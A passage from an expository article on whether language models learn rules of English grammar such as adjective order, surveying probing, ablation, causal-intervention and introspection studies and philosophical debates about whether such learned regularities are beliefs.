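Even perfect results on the Eiffel Tower would be little evidence about grammar, because the sentences about the tower all express a single fact in different words. A rule of adjective order has to cover hundreds of adjectives and many pairs that the model has never seen, so a common cause of the model's choices of order would have to be far more general.

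### Reading grammaticality from the activations

String probability mixes grammaticality with other things, such as how likely the message is. Wang and colleagues used a probe to test whether a model's activations contain a cleaner signal of grammaticality. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text in the Penn Treebank and old books in Project Gutenberg, and made a corrupted copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. Deletion turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his, Nelly?"

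They ran the sentences through six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, recorded the activations at the last token and trained a linear classifier to tell the originals from the copies:

P(grammatical) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the classifier learns, and b is a constant. To compute w · h, the classifier multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The language model doesn't change during this training. Because the classifier can only compute a weighted sum, it can't succeed unless the information is already fairly easy to read from the activations.

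The labels were imperfect, and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with about 6% of the sample it checked. The probe still worked on test sentences with much subtler errors, such as "The cats licked itself". The table gives approximate ranges for the six models. For single sentences, the score is the sorting measure Hu and colleagues used, on which guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | Probe | String probability |
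|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, minimal pairs | 80–88% right | 75–80% right |
| BLiMP, single sentences | 0.72–0.79 | 0.58–0.62 |
| CoLA, single sentences | 0.75–0.82 | 0.63–0.69 |
| SyntaxGym, single sentences | 0.58–0.69 | 0.52–0.54 |

The probe's advantage is modest for pairs and larger for single sentences. String probability was better than the probe for all six models in two categories of minimal pairs, one testing words like "themselves" and the other testing sentences that leave out repeated words.

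The probe also seems to detect something other than string probability. It did worse than string probability on pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". On the grammar tests, the rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.09 and 0.47. Giving the probe the string probability as an extra input did not consistently improve its results.

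Although Wang and colleagues trained the probe only on English, it worked to some extent in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. With the largest Gemma model, the probe scored 0.83 on single sentences in Swedish, compared with 0.66 for string probability, and 0.67 in Chinese, compared with 0.58. With the smallest Llama model, its advantage over string probability was tiny in most languages, and on Dutch minimal pairs string probability was better in all four models they tested. But because the probe works at all in Chinese, the signal it picks up cannot consist only of familiar sequences of English words.

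Information about grammaticality is spread through much of the network, though some parts carry more of it than others. A probe that used only about ten of the model's tens of thousands of activations did fairly well. Ten activations chosen at random also did fairly well, though not as well as the best ten.

Wang and colleagues don't report results for adjective order, but their probe would be a good way to test it. If a model treats adjective order as a matter of style, the probe should give "the wooden large box" about the same score as "the large wooden box", even though the model assigns the second phrase a higher probability. A clearly lower score for the first would suggest that the model treats the unusual order more like a grammatical error. The training data would need one change, because shuffling five words sometimes swaps two adjectives, and the probe would learn to count that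 as an error.

### What a probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that information is present in the model's activations, but not that the model uses it.

If a probe can identify from a model's activations whether an adjective describes size or material, that doesn't show that the model uses this information to order adjectives. The information also helps predict nouns, because "spoon" is likely after "wooden" and "mistake" is not. The model might use it only for that and order adjectives some other way, and the probe would work equally well. A probe can also memorize the label of each adjective in its training data, so it should be tested on adjectives it wasn't trained on.

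Yang and colleagues combined a probe with an intervention to study pairs such as "men and women". They trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to predict how strongly web text favours one order of a pair over the other. They kept all translations of a pair together when they divided the data, so a probe could not succeed just because it had been trained on the same pair in another language. The probes partly recovered the strength of the preference, mainly in the middle and later layers. When Yang and colleagues added the direction found by a probe to the activations in one layer, the model's preferences between the two orders changed.

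Of the published experiments, this one comes closest to intervening on adjective order, but it doesn't test for a rule. The probes predicted how fixed the order of a pair is, not which word comes first. A model could represent in one place that a pair is a set phrase, even if it had stored the order of every phrase separately. The experiment shows that a general property of word pairs can influence their order, but it doesn't show that the orders of different pairs have a common cause.

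### Switching off units

The best studies of interventions on grammar deal with stricter rules than adjective order. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, examined seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used the 67 kinds of minimal pair in BLiMP, with 1,000 pairs of each kind. For each kind, they found the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the correct and incorrect sentences. Then they set those units to zero and tested the model on pairs they had not used to find the units.

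Switching off the selected 1% of units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for a random 1%. The drop was 20.9 points in a Gemma model, 12.7 in a Mistral model and 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. The selected units matter in some models, but the models keep most of their ability without them. Either other units can do the same work or the mechanism is spread over many more than 1% of units.

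To see whether different rules depend on the same units, Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured how much the sets overlap.

| Sets of units compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same kind of pair, different sentences | 63–95% |
| Two tests of agreement between determiner and noun ("these boxes") | 69% |
| Two tests of agreement between subject and verb | 40% |
| Two tests of agreement with words like "themselves" | 23% |
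| Tests of different types of agreement | 15–23% |
| Agreement and other rules | 6–8% |
| Two random sets | about 1% |

They conclude that different types of agreement use shared resources, and that the models have no general-purpose units for grammar. No unit appeared in the sets for all 67 kinds of pair. In a comparison of 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject–verb agreement.

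One of their controls makes the overlap between types of agreement less impressive. They replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with other words of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to this change overlapped by 13% with the agreement units, only slightly less than the 15% overlap between the least similar types of agreement. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to changed words in general.

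The overlap is also only a correlation. To show a common cause, researchers would have to switch off the units for subject–verb agreement and see whether the model also starts to accept "these box". Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that further interventions are needed to determine how important the shared units are.

### Moving a feature from one sentence to another

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested more directly for a common cause in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*. In "I know who the man liked", "who" stands for the person the man liked, so no object follows "liked". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Many constructions have a filler and a gap, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked".

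The experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in whether they have a filler. After "I know who the man liked", the sentence can end with a full stop. "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". Boguraev and colleagues searched the activations of Pythia models for a direction that carries this difference. They then gave the sentence without a filler the value that the other sentence had in that direction:

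new b = b + (s · a − b · a) a

Here b is the activation in "I know that the man liked", s is the matching activation in "I know who the man liked", and a is the direction, a vector of length 1. The product s · a measures how far s extends along a. The formula changes b so that it extends as far along a as s does, and leaves the rest of b unchanged. If a carries the information that there is a filler, this change should make a full stop more probable after "liked" and "him" less probable.

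The search picks the direction that makes this work best, so we should expect it to succeed with the same construction. It matters more whether a direction learned from six constructions also works on a seventh. Boguraev and colleagues measured the effect as a log odds ratio, the change in the logarithm of the odds between the two continuations. They also varied whether the filler was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). The table shows the average effects for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, calculated from their regression coefficients.

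| Word where they intervened | Construction used in the search, same type of filler | New construction, same type of filler | New construction, other type of filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler ("who") | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| "the" | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Noun ("man") | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Verb ("liked") | 11.6 | 10.8 | 6.8 |

With natural logarithms, an effect of 2.5 multiplies the odds by about twelve. The effects at the verb are much larger but harder to interpret, because the verb comes right before the word the model has to predict. A direction found there may encode little more than the fact that a full stop comes next. To check this, Boguraev and colleagues included a control with the same endings but no filler, in which the verb either needs an object ("liked") or doesn't ("ran"). Another control used subject–verb agreement. Both showed significantly less transfer than the new constructions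 at every position. Results for models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were similar.

The effects at "the" are good evidence that the model uses one mechanism for several constructions, because the model has not yet reached the verb at that point and the direction works on a construction that wasn't used to find it. But the mechanism isn't fully general, since its effect depends on whether the filler is a person or a thing. The usual grammatical account of these sentences makes no such distinction.

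Directions learned from common constructions tended to work on rarer ones, but the reverse was less true. In a sample of 16,622 sentences from the web, Boguraev and colleagues counted 308 embedded questions, like the "I know who" sentence, but only 6 sentences like "What the man built was a chair". Directions learned from questions worked well on this rare type. The researchers suggest that a model learns a mechanism from common constructions and reuses it for similar ones that are rare in its training data.

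Two constructions were exceptions. Relative clauses were the most common construction, with 504 examples, but their directions transferred poorly. Sentences like "Actually, the boy, the man liked" were rare but benefited little from the others. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how much these constructions differ from the rest. This is plausible, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and seven constructions are too few to test it properly.

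Directions learned from sentences with one clause were also less effective in longer sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", where the filler and its gap are in different clauses. They worked at the beginning, lost most of their effect around "said that the" and regained some of it at "liked". A single rule that connected any filler to any gap would have carried the information through the whole sentence.

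*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a later study of how models learn these constructions, accepts that a shared representation exists despite the unequal contributions. It also describes the stronger effects for matching fillers as a kind of "lexical boost", an effect psychologists have found in people, who are more likely to repeat a sentence structure when some of the words are the same. Boguraev and colleagues leave open how systematic a mechanism must be to count as a rule, and they point out that human grammar may have equally unclear boundaries.

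Davies's condition seems to be partly met here, because a common cause contributes to the model's behaviour across several constructions but does not fully explain it. Kryvosheieva and colleagues contrast this with their own finding that models have no general units for grammar. The two studies are more compatible than that suggests, because both found much more sharing among related constructions than between unrelated ones. The direction for fillers, for example, had little effect on subject–verb agreement. The studies also looked for different things, and a search for the most active 1% of units could miss a direction, which can involve every unit in a layer.

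### An experiment for adjective order

Nobody seems to have published an intervention study of adjective order. Jumelet and colleagues did not change any activations, but they found that most of the preference arises when the model predicts the second adjective, which suggests starting there.

Researchers could first use phrases with only one adjective, such as "the huge box" and "the plastic box", to find the direction that best separates size adjectives from material adjectives. They should leave "large" and "wooden" out of this search. Then they would use Boguraev and colleagues' formula to give "large" the value of a typical material adjective and "wooden" the value of a typical size adjective.

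They would have to change the first adjective in both orders, because a causal model predicts the second adjective before processing it. In the earlier invented example, "wooden" had a log probability of −5.1 after "large", and "large" had −8.7 after "wooden". Suppose the intervention changes these to −7.5 and −6.5 and leaves the other values unchanged. Both phrases then total −16.6, and the preference falls from 4.6 to 0.

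One such result would be weak evidence, so the researchers would repeat the test with many adjective pairs. If the model uses a common mechanism for size and material adjectives, the preference should also shrink when "large" is paired with "plastic", "steel" or "leather", and when other size adjectives are paired with any of these. If the model handles each adjective separately, a direction learned from "huge" and "plastic" should have little effect on "large". The researchers could also test colour adjectives. "Red" normally comes after "large" but before "wooden", so marking "large" as a material adjective should also make "red" less probable after it.

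As a control, the researchers should move the activations equally far in random directions, which ought to have much less effect. They should also check that subject–verb agreement still works.

A harder problem is that size and material are classes of meaning, so the intervention might turn "large" into something like "plastic". The order would then change even in a model that had no rule and had simply stored every pair. The model's noun predictions can help detect this, because "crowd" is natural after "large" but not after "plastic". If the intervention weakens the preference for one adjective order while "crowd" stays about as probable as before, it has probably changed how the model orders "large" without replacing its meaning. If the two always change together, the experiment cannot separate a rule about classes from stored knowledge about similar words.

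The same method could help with Quine's question. Researchers could use people's ratings to look for another direction that tracks how subjective an adjective is. They could then shift "large" along one direction while keeping its value on the other fixed. If its order relative to many other adjectives depends on its class and not on its subjectivity, the model follows a rule about classes, even if both rules predict "large wooden box".

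## Asking the model to judge and state the rule

Asking a chatbot about adjective order is much easier than changing its activations, and linguists have long done something similar with people. They show native speakers a sentence, ask whether it sounds right, and work out the grammar from the answers. An answer to a question about language is called a metalinguistic judgement. Linguists usually assume that people's judgements reflect the knowledge they use when they speak. Researchers can test whether the same is true of a language model by comparing its answers with the probabilities it uses to generate text.

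### Three ways to ask about a box

The method in the earlier sections compares string probabilities without asking the model a question. In the invented example, "large wooden box" scored 4.6 higher than "wooden large box".

A researcher can also put two sentences into a prompt, one with each phrase, and ask which is the better English sentence, 1 or 2. The reply gives a score too, since the model assigns a probability to "1" and to "2" as the next token. Models often favour one of the options whatever it contains, so researchers ask twice, swap the sentences the second time, and average:

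judgement = ½ · [ log P("1" | q1) − log P("2" | q1) + log P("2" | q2) − log P("1" | q2) ]

Here q1 is the question with the usual order as option 1, and q2 is the question with the usual order as option 2. Suppose a model gives "1" a log probability of −0.3 and "2" −1.4 after q1, and "1" −0.5 and "2" −1.0 after q2. It picks option 1 both times, so its two answers contradict each other. But the log probability of "1" exceeds that of "2" by 1.1 when "large wooden box" is option 1, and by only 0.5 when it is option 2, so the score is (1.1 − 0.5) / 2, or 0.3 in favour of the usual order.

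The most demanding method is to ask the model for the rule and then have it apply the rule to new words. Suppose "vost" means "big enough to stand in" and "drell" means "made of dried mud". A model that can use the rule should choose "a vost drell box" over "a drell vost box", although neither phrase can have occurred in its training text. Researchers can also test the model without asking it a question, by putting the same definitions at the start of a story and measuring which order is more probable later on. A model might state that size comes before material and choose "vost drell" when asked, but still give both orders the same probability in the story, which would suggest that the rule it can state does not guide the English it produces.

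### Why the answers can disagree

Besides knowing the language, a model asked to judge two sentences has to work out what the researcher wants, compare the sentences and answer "1" or "2". A small model may fail at any of these steps even if it orders adjectives correctly in its own text.

The wording of the question also matters, and more for adjective order than for agreement. If adjective order is a soft constraint, "the wooden large box" can be grammatical and still sound worse than "the large wooden box", so "Is it grammatical?" and "Which sounds better?" have different right answers. A model that calls "wooden large box" grammatical but prefers the usual order behaves much like Leivada's Greek speakers.

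A third source of disagreement is that many articles and language courses present this rule as a list, and a model trained on them can repeat the list regardless of how it orders adjectives itself. When asked for a judgment, it might then apply the list too strictly and reject "a Chinese brown bear", even though it gives that phrase a reasonable probability in a text about zoos.

### The first comparisons

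In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three models to judge sentences and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a tendency to say yes. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, warned against drawing large conclusions from models' answers, as researchers had begun to do. A model that fails such a test may lack the rule, or it may have the rule but be unable to report it.

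Hu and Levy tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family with 80 million to 3 billion parameters and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judge single sentences, and choose between the two sentences of a minimal pair. For each task, they measured the probabilities directly and also asked the models in three ways.

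Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. Asking worked better when the models saw both sentences of a pair than when they judged one at a time. The two kinds of score correlated quite well when the question was "What word is most likely to come next?", but less well as the task became less like predicting a word, such as when the models had to judge whole sentences. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt cannot show that a model lacks a rule of grammar.

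In 2024 Jennifer Hu, Kyle Mahowald, Gary Lupyan, Anna Ivanova and Roger Levy replied to Dentella's team in *PNAS*, which had also published the earlier study, and argued that models agree with human judgements on key constructions. Leivada, Günther and Dentella answered that the reply overstated what models can do because it held people and models to different standards. The models in this exchange are now several generations old, so the low accuracy reported in 2023 is weak evidence about current ones. The disagreement about method has lasted longer. Leivada's side wants models to take the same test as people, while Hu's side argues that the same test is not equivalent for a system that has to learn how to take it.

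### Does a model consult its own probabilities?

Even if a model answers correctly, it may not be introspecting. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested for introspection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Introspection would mean that a model's answers draw on its own string probabilities in a way that no other model's answers could.

To test whether a model has special access to its own probabilities, researchers can compare its answers with the probabilities of a near-twin, a model with the same design and training text but trained on that text in a different order. If the model's answers fit the twin's probabilities as well as its own, they show no special access. A comparison is needed because a model's answers and its probabilities may both match the truth. A less similar model is a weaker comparison. Suppose model A's answers correlate at 0.20 with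 A's own probabilities and at 0.10 with model B's. The difference could be a sign of self-knowledge, but it could also arise because A and B learned from different text.

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. The OLMo models included such near-twins. The researchers asked the models in eight ways about 670 minimal pairs of sentences from BLiMP and 378 from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Some questions were about grammar, and one was "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?"

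Models did well with both methods. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the researchers compared string probabilities, and the larger ones were more accurate when asked for a judgment. About a third of the pairs come from a journal in which linguists mark bad sentences with an asterisk, so a large model's training data may have included some of the answers. The two methods often disagreed about individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

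For the main test, Song and colleagues kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since easy pairs would make all models look alike. They then ran a second experiment on word prediction, with 1,000 items from each of four kinds of text. Two were ordinary text, from Wikipedia and from news articles published after most of the models' training had ended. The other two were nonsense that looks grammatical and random strings of words. In these, neither of the two possible continuations is correct, so a model's answers and its probabilities can't agree just because both are right.

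The table gives the average correlations between a model's answers and string probabilities for the OLMo models, calculated from the regression coefficients that Song and colleagues report.

| Test material | Probabilities of other OLMo models | The model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, pairs with disagreement | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
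| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| Nonsense | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Across all 21 models, one model's answers predicted another's probabilities better when the two models were similar, but a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would explain. Song and colleagues conclude that models do have explicit knowledge of grammar, but that it is distinct from the knowledge they use to assign probabilities to text.

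The results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Near-twins differ so little that a report on one will also fit the other. If one OLMo model prefers "large wooden box" by 4.6 and its twin by 4.5, an answer that came straight from the first model's probabilities would match both equally well. The test can therefore detect access only to what is peculiar to a model, and on the grammar pairs the twins' string probabilities were almost as similar to each other as each model's were to themselves. The twins should differ more on nonsense and random words, but there the models answered more or less at random when asked. The low agreement between answers and probabilities is separate evidence that the answers don't simply follow the probabilities, though some of the disagreement must come from mistakes in answering.

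Earlier studies had found signs of self-knowledge. In 2025 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own replies to hypothetical questions, and each did so better than another model could. Song and colleagues point out that Binder's team trained those models specially for the task and did not control for how similar they were. They also acknowledge that larger or commercial models might give a positive result.

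### Stress, capitals and "only"

The capitals in "Take a WOODEN large box" mark stress, which can also affect whether a sentence is true. If Mary gave her teacher a book, her friend another, and nothing else to anyone, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Linguists call the stressed part the focus. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (October 2026), Pasternak used such sentences to compare the two methods again, with newer models.

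Pasternak wrote 282 minimal pairs of six types. Some contain "only", "too" or words like "usually". Others answer a question. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, the stress belongs on "senator" in "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR". The rest reject or correct something, as in "Sarah didn't buy the GREEN shirt". Both sentences in each pair are good English on their own, and only the preceding context favours one. He marked the focus in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, which made 2,256 pairs in total.

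The 17 post-trained models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had between 600 million and 35 billion parameters. Pasternak measured string probabilities, asked the models to choose between the two sentences (forced choice), and asked for a yes or no on each sentence separately. As a control, he also removed the contexts. Larger models still scored slightly above chance, because some words are more natural places for stress than others, but they did far better with the contexts.

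String probability beat chance in every model, and in the smaller models it also beat both kinds of question. Forced choice improved with model size and overtook string probability in a few larger models, by a wide margin in three of the Gemma 4 models. The largest Gemma model reached 95.3% with one wording of the question and 91.7% with another.

Pasternak suspected that string probability did worse here because chatbots rarely produce capitals or bold type unless someone else has used them first. Both sentences of a pair then have very low probabilities, and the difference between them is noisy. In a forced choice, the odd formatting is already in the prompt, so it doesn't matter how rarely the model would write it. If this is right, even odder formatting should harm string probability more. To test this, he replaced the capitals and bold type with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$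 yesterday", and ran everything again.

String probability still beat chance in all 17 models, which suggests the models have learned something more general than what capitals mean. But string probability lost more accuracy than forced choice, even after Pasternak allowed for its higher starting accuracy in many models. Forced choice was significantly better in twelve cases, up from five. Yes-or-no questions now gave results close to chance.

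The prediction came true, which supports his explanation well, but the role of post-training is still unclear. Pasternak measured the probability of each sentence as a chatbot's reply, and post-training strongly affects how chatbots format their replies. Running the test on the same models before post-training would show whether string probability does badly on unusual text in general or only on text that developers have trained chatbots not to write.

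The result also matters for testing adjective order in context. People rarely write "Take a wooden large box", even when a contrast makes that order appropriate. A large model might therefore give the sentence a low probability but still judge it appropriate when asked. If so, asking which order suits the situation would be the better test, at least for large models.

Pasternak accepts the older explanation that small models do badly when asked because judging a sentence is an extra task on top of knowing the language, and that larger models master this task. That leaves open what larger models draw on when they judge a sentence. He stresses that Song and colleagues' finding of no introspection rests on null results, but he considers what would follow if they were right.

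One interpretation is that a model's judgements rest on facts about grammar, learned like a bread recipe or a chess opening. String probability would then be the meaningful measure of its command of the language, and good answers would be irrelevant. The other is that judgements depend on what the model uses to interpret text, and string probability on what it uses to produce text. A language model needs both, and they may not be the same. Pasternak compares them to comprehension and production in people, while warning about anthropomorphism.

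His data fit the second reading somewhat better. No textbook explains that "$:#" marks stress, so the models had to infer this from the sentence. They could still have combined that inference with textbook facts about "only", so the experiment doesn't rule out the first reading.

Adjective order offers a sharper test, because the textbook list and actual usage sometimes conflict. After a sentence about a brown bear from China, a model that relied on the list when asked would still choose "a brown Chinese bear" over "a Chinese brown bear", while one that relied on its ordinary understanding of English would accept the second phrase. The invented adjectives would also help, because if a model trained without the list still chose "vost drell box" when asked, it could not be reciting a fact. Researchers could train such a model by removing articles about adjective order from the training data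 and leaving the adjectives themselves.

### Models as linguists

Some researchers have also asked models to analyse the structure of sentences, as linguists do. In 2023 Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes tested whether models such as GPT-4 could, for example, draw a syntactic tree, a diagram that shows which words group together. Hu and Levy note that this is metalinguistic in a different sense from their own tests. To draw a tree, a model has to apply a theory of grammar, but it need not use the probabilities it assigns to strings.

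Several newer results appeared in an exchange in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. It began with *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) and continued with 25 commentaries and a reply. Futrell worked on the adjective-order theories described earlier, and Mahowald co-authored the introspection study.

Futrell and Mahowald discuss a test similar to the question about invented adjectives. In 2025 Elliot Murphy and colleagues told models that "glart" can mean both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing, and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. They counted the models' answers as failures. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, say they are not sure of the right answer themselves, because it depends on whether the verb takes an object. They gave the question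 to recent versions of ChatGPT and Claude and judged the replies excellent. Since this was one question and they were the only judges, the result mainly shows that the older failure is out of date.

Murphy and colleagues also asked for a syntax tree, based on Chomsky's minimalist theory, for "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". As quoted in Gary Lupyan's commentary, this sentence has three subjects but only two verbs, so it seems to be missing one. The right response would be to point that out, which many people would also fail to do.

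Simple judgements in a smaller language are a fairer test. Bjarki Ármannsson, Iris Edda Nowenstein and Einar Freyr Sigurðsson tested language models on a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic that speakers follow without exception. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, and nearly all the others scored below chance. The researchers estimate that children learn the pattern from at most twenty million words, which is probably a small part of the Icelandic text the models were trained on. The models were state of the art in 2024, and newer ones may do better. Even so, the result is a reason not to generalise from English, which has the most training text and the most articles about its grammar.

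Lupyan has informally tested where the ability to judge sentences comes from. GPT-5 was as good as adults at inventing sentences that are grammatical but meaningless. Models that had only been pre-trained could write implausible sentences, such as one about a cat barking at a dog, but struggled to write ungrammatical or truly meaningless ones on request. The ability seemed to appear after a little further training on example instructions, none of which involved judging grammar. If larger studies confirm this, models acquire the knowledge behind their judgements in pre-training, and post-training mostly teaches them to use it to answer questions.

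### Does it matter whether a model can state the rule?

In their main article, Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position between linguists who dismiss language models and engineers who think the models have made linguistics obsolete. They think models learn real grammatical structure, and that linguists can study them as working examples of how a system might learn a language from use, without built-in rules. Their evidence comes from minimal pairs, probes and interventions, none of which require a model to explain anything.

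Lupyan goes further and calls the demand for syntactic trees absurd. He argues that speakers should be judged by how they use language, since his five-year-old is highly competent but can neither draw a tree nor say what makes a sentence ungrammatical.

The argument works well against inferring from a bad explanation that a model doesn't know the language, since most adults who say "large wooden box" could not give a good explanation either. It is weaker against the other complaint in the commentary by Murphy, Morosi, Leivada and Nevins, which is that models do not reliably tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They mention a string beginning "Eight eighteen resigned seventeen", which a model accepted as grammatical. Adult speakers can reject such strings without any training in linguistics, so accepting them distinguishes a model from speakers in a way that drawing poor tree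 diagrams does not. Hu and Levy's comparison should settle whether the difference lies in the model's grammar or in how it answers questions. If the model also gives the string a higher probability than a well-matched grammatical one, the fault probably lies in its grammar.

Roni Katzir, who did not take part in the exchange, rejects applying the distinction between competence and performance to language models. In 2023 he used ChatGPT's comparisons of sentences to argue that models are poor theories of human language. People make slips that don't reflect their competence, and can correct them given more time. He said that a language model computes the same probabilities however long one waits, so its mistakes show what it lacks. Hu and Levy reply that the distinction does apply to models, with string probability as the competence and answers to prompts as the performance. They add that models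 often correct their mistakes after seeing a few examples or writing out their reasoning before answering. Many chatbots now reason this way by default, so extra time does help them, and this part of Katzir's argument no longer holds.

Bolhuis, Moro, Crain and Fong call language models useless for linguistics because a model learns from strings of words, whereas the human mind builds nested structures, needs little input to do so, and can tell possible languages from impossible ones. Their objection would still apply even if a model could explain every rule in a grammar book.

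In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald call this the "String Statistics Strawman". Children learn language from a stream of sound, yet nobody concludes that they can represent only sound. A system can assign probabilities to strings and still build nested structures, as probabilistic grammars do. Experiments have to determine whether a particular model does so, and Futrell and Mahowald think probes and interventions have already shown nested structure in current models.

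They agree with Lupyan about stating rules. They are interested in whether a model can do a linguist's work, because such a model could be useful in research, but they don't think a model has to do this to have learned a grammar. They also suggest that a model may use an entirely different system to answer questions about language than to write.

If that suggestion is right and answers come from a separate system, neither side can use a model's answers about adjective order as evidence of how well it orders adjectives when it writes. Lupyan's observation that GPT-4 judged sentences better than people did in the 2024 study would then tell us little about how GPT-4 writes. To find out whether judging and writing are connected, researchers would have to change one and see whether the other changes. They could train a model on text that puts material before size, without mentioning a rule, and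 then ask it which order is correct. If the model still recommended "large wooden box" while writing "wooden large box", it would be stating a different rule from the one it followed.

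## Deciding whether the learned regularity is a belief

Suppose a chatbot writes "large wooden box" in its stories and, when asked, says that size adjectives come before material adjectives in English. Many people would say that it believes this. But the state that orders adjectives in the stories may not be the one that produces the answer, and some philosophers would deny that either state is a belief. To judge their arguments, we first have to say what the belief would be about.

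### What the belief would be about

A belief about adjective order could be more or less general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* distinguishes knowing a rule of English, such as that a determiner, an adjective and a noun can form a noun phrase, from knowing principles that hold in every human language. Similarly, a model might believe only that "large wooden box" is the usual phrase, or that size adjectives come before material adjectives in English, or that subjective adjectives stand farther from the noun in all languages. Pythia's results on unseen pairs suggest that it learned something more general than single phrases, but they don't show how general.

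It is also unclear whether the belief would be about people or about text, and there may be no belief at all.

| What the state is about | What would make it wrong | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers put "large" before "wooden" | Speakers use the other order, whatever the training text contains | Good evidence about speakers, including evidence that the text misrepresents them |
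| The training text puts "large" before "wooden" | The text has the other order | Evidence about the text |
| Nothing, because the state is only a disposition | Nothing | Anything that alters the network, whether or not it is evidence |

Suppose developers trained a model only on the catalogues of a furniture importer who always writes "wooden large box". The model would learn to prefer that order. Its state would be mistaken if it were about English speakers and correct if it were about the training text, but a mere disposition would be neither mistaken nor correct. Glass, for example, is disposed to break when hit, without representing anything about hammers. Even a single internal cause of the kind Davies requires might be no more than a disposition.

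With ordinary training text, all three accounts predict the same preference, so the usual tests can't distinguish them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that if language models have implicit beliefs, these are about statistical correlations between tokens, since training teaches them only to predict tokens. But the training objective doesn't determine what a model's internal states represent. Information about speakers could help predict what they wrote, so a model might use it.

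### Why a speaker's grammar may not be a belief

Even people's grasp of grammar may not be a belief. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who learns from a few examples to sort sentences into "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". He hears a new sentence and believes it is grammatical, but he can't say why. Some state of his mind must store information about the grammar of his language. Stich calls such states subdoxastic, meaning that they help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

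Stored rules of grammar differ from beliefs in two ways. People can normally report their beliefs and become conscious of them, whereas speakers do not recognise the rules of their own grammar when they hear them stated. Beliefs also combine freely with other beliefs. In Stich's example, a linguist believes a rule of grammar and also believes that if the rule holds, Chomsky is seriously mistaken, so she can conclude that he is. A speaker who merely has the rule stored cannot draw that conclusion from it, even if he accepts the same conditional.

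The same would apply to a bet on adjective order. Suppose a friend owes you ten pounds if English puts size before material. You may have said "large wooden box" all your life without realising that you have won. You could work it out by trying a few phrases and noticing the pattern, but Stich would probably say that this creates a new belief. He discusses an experiment in which men found a photo of a girl more attractive than an almost identical one because her pupils had been enlarged. He says that if a question draws their attention to the pupils, the men form a new belief about pupil size, although some state in them had already registered it.

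Unlike this speaker, a chatbot can state the rule and draw conclusions from it. But it may be like Stich's linguist, whose explicit belief about a rule is separate from the stored rule she uses when she speaks. Song and colleagues' introspection results leave open whether a model's answers are connected to its probabilities.

To find out whether the ordering state itself supports inferences, researchers could train a model on text without articles about adjective order. They could then tell it that a safe opens to the left if English puts size before material and to the right otherwise, and ask which way to turn the handle. If the model got such questions right only after writing out example phrases, it would resemble the speaker with the bet. Reliable answers without written examples would suggest that the stored regularity is available for reasoning on other subjects, though the network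 might still have compared examples internally.

One reply to Stich is that requiring awareness for belief is too strict. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, notes that we sometimes attribute a mental state to people who cannot put its content into words. Stich himself allows for unconscious beliefs if some mechanism blocks a person's access to them. Requiring a language model to have conscious experience would also turn a question about grammar into one about consciousness, which no test of adjective order could answer.

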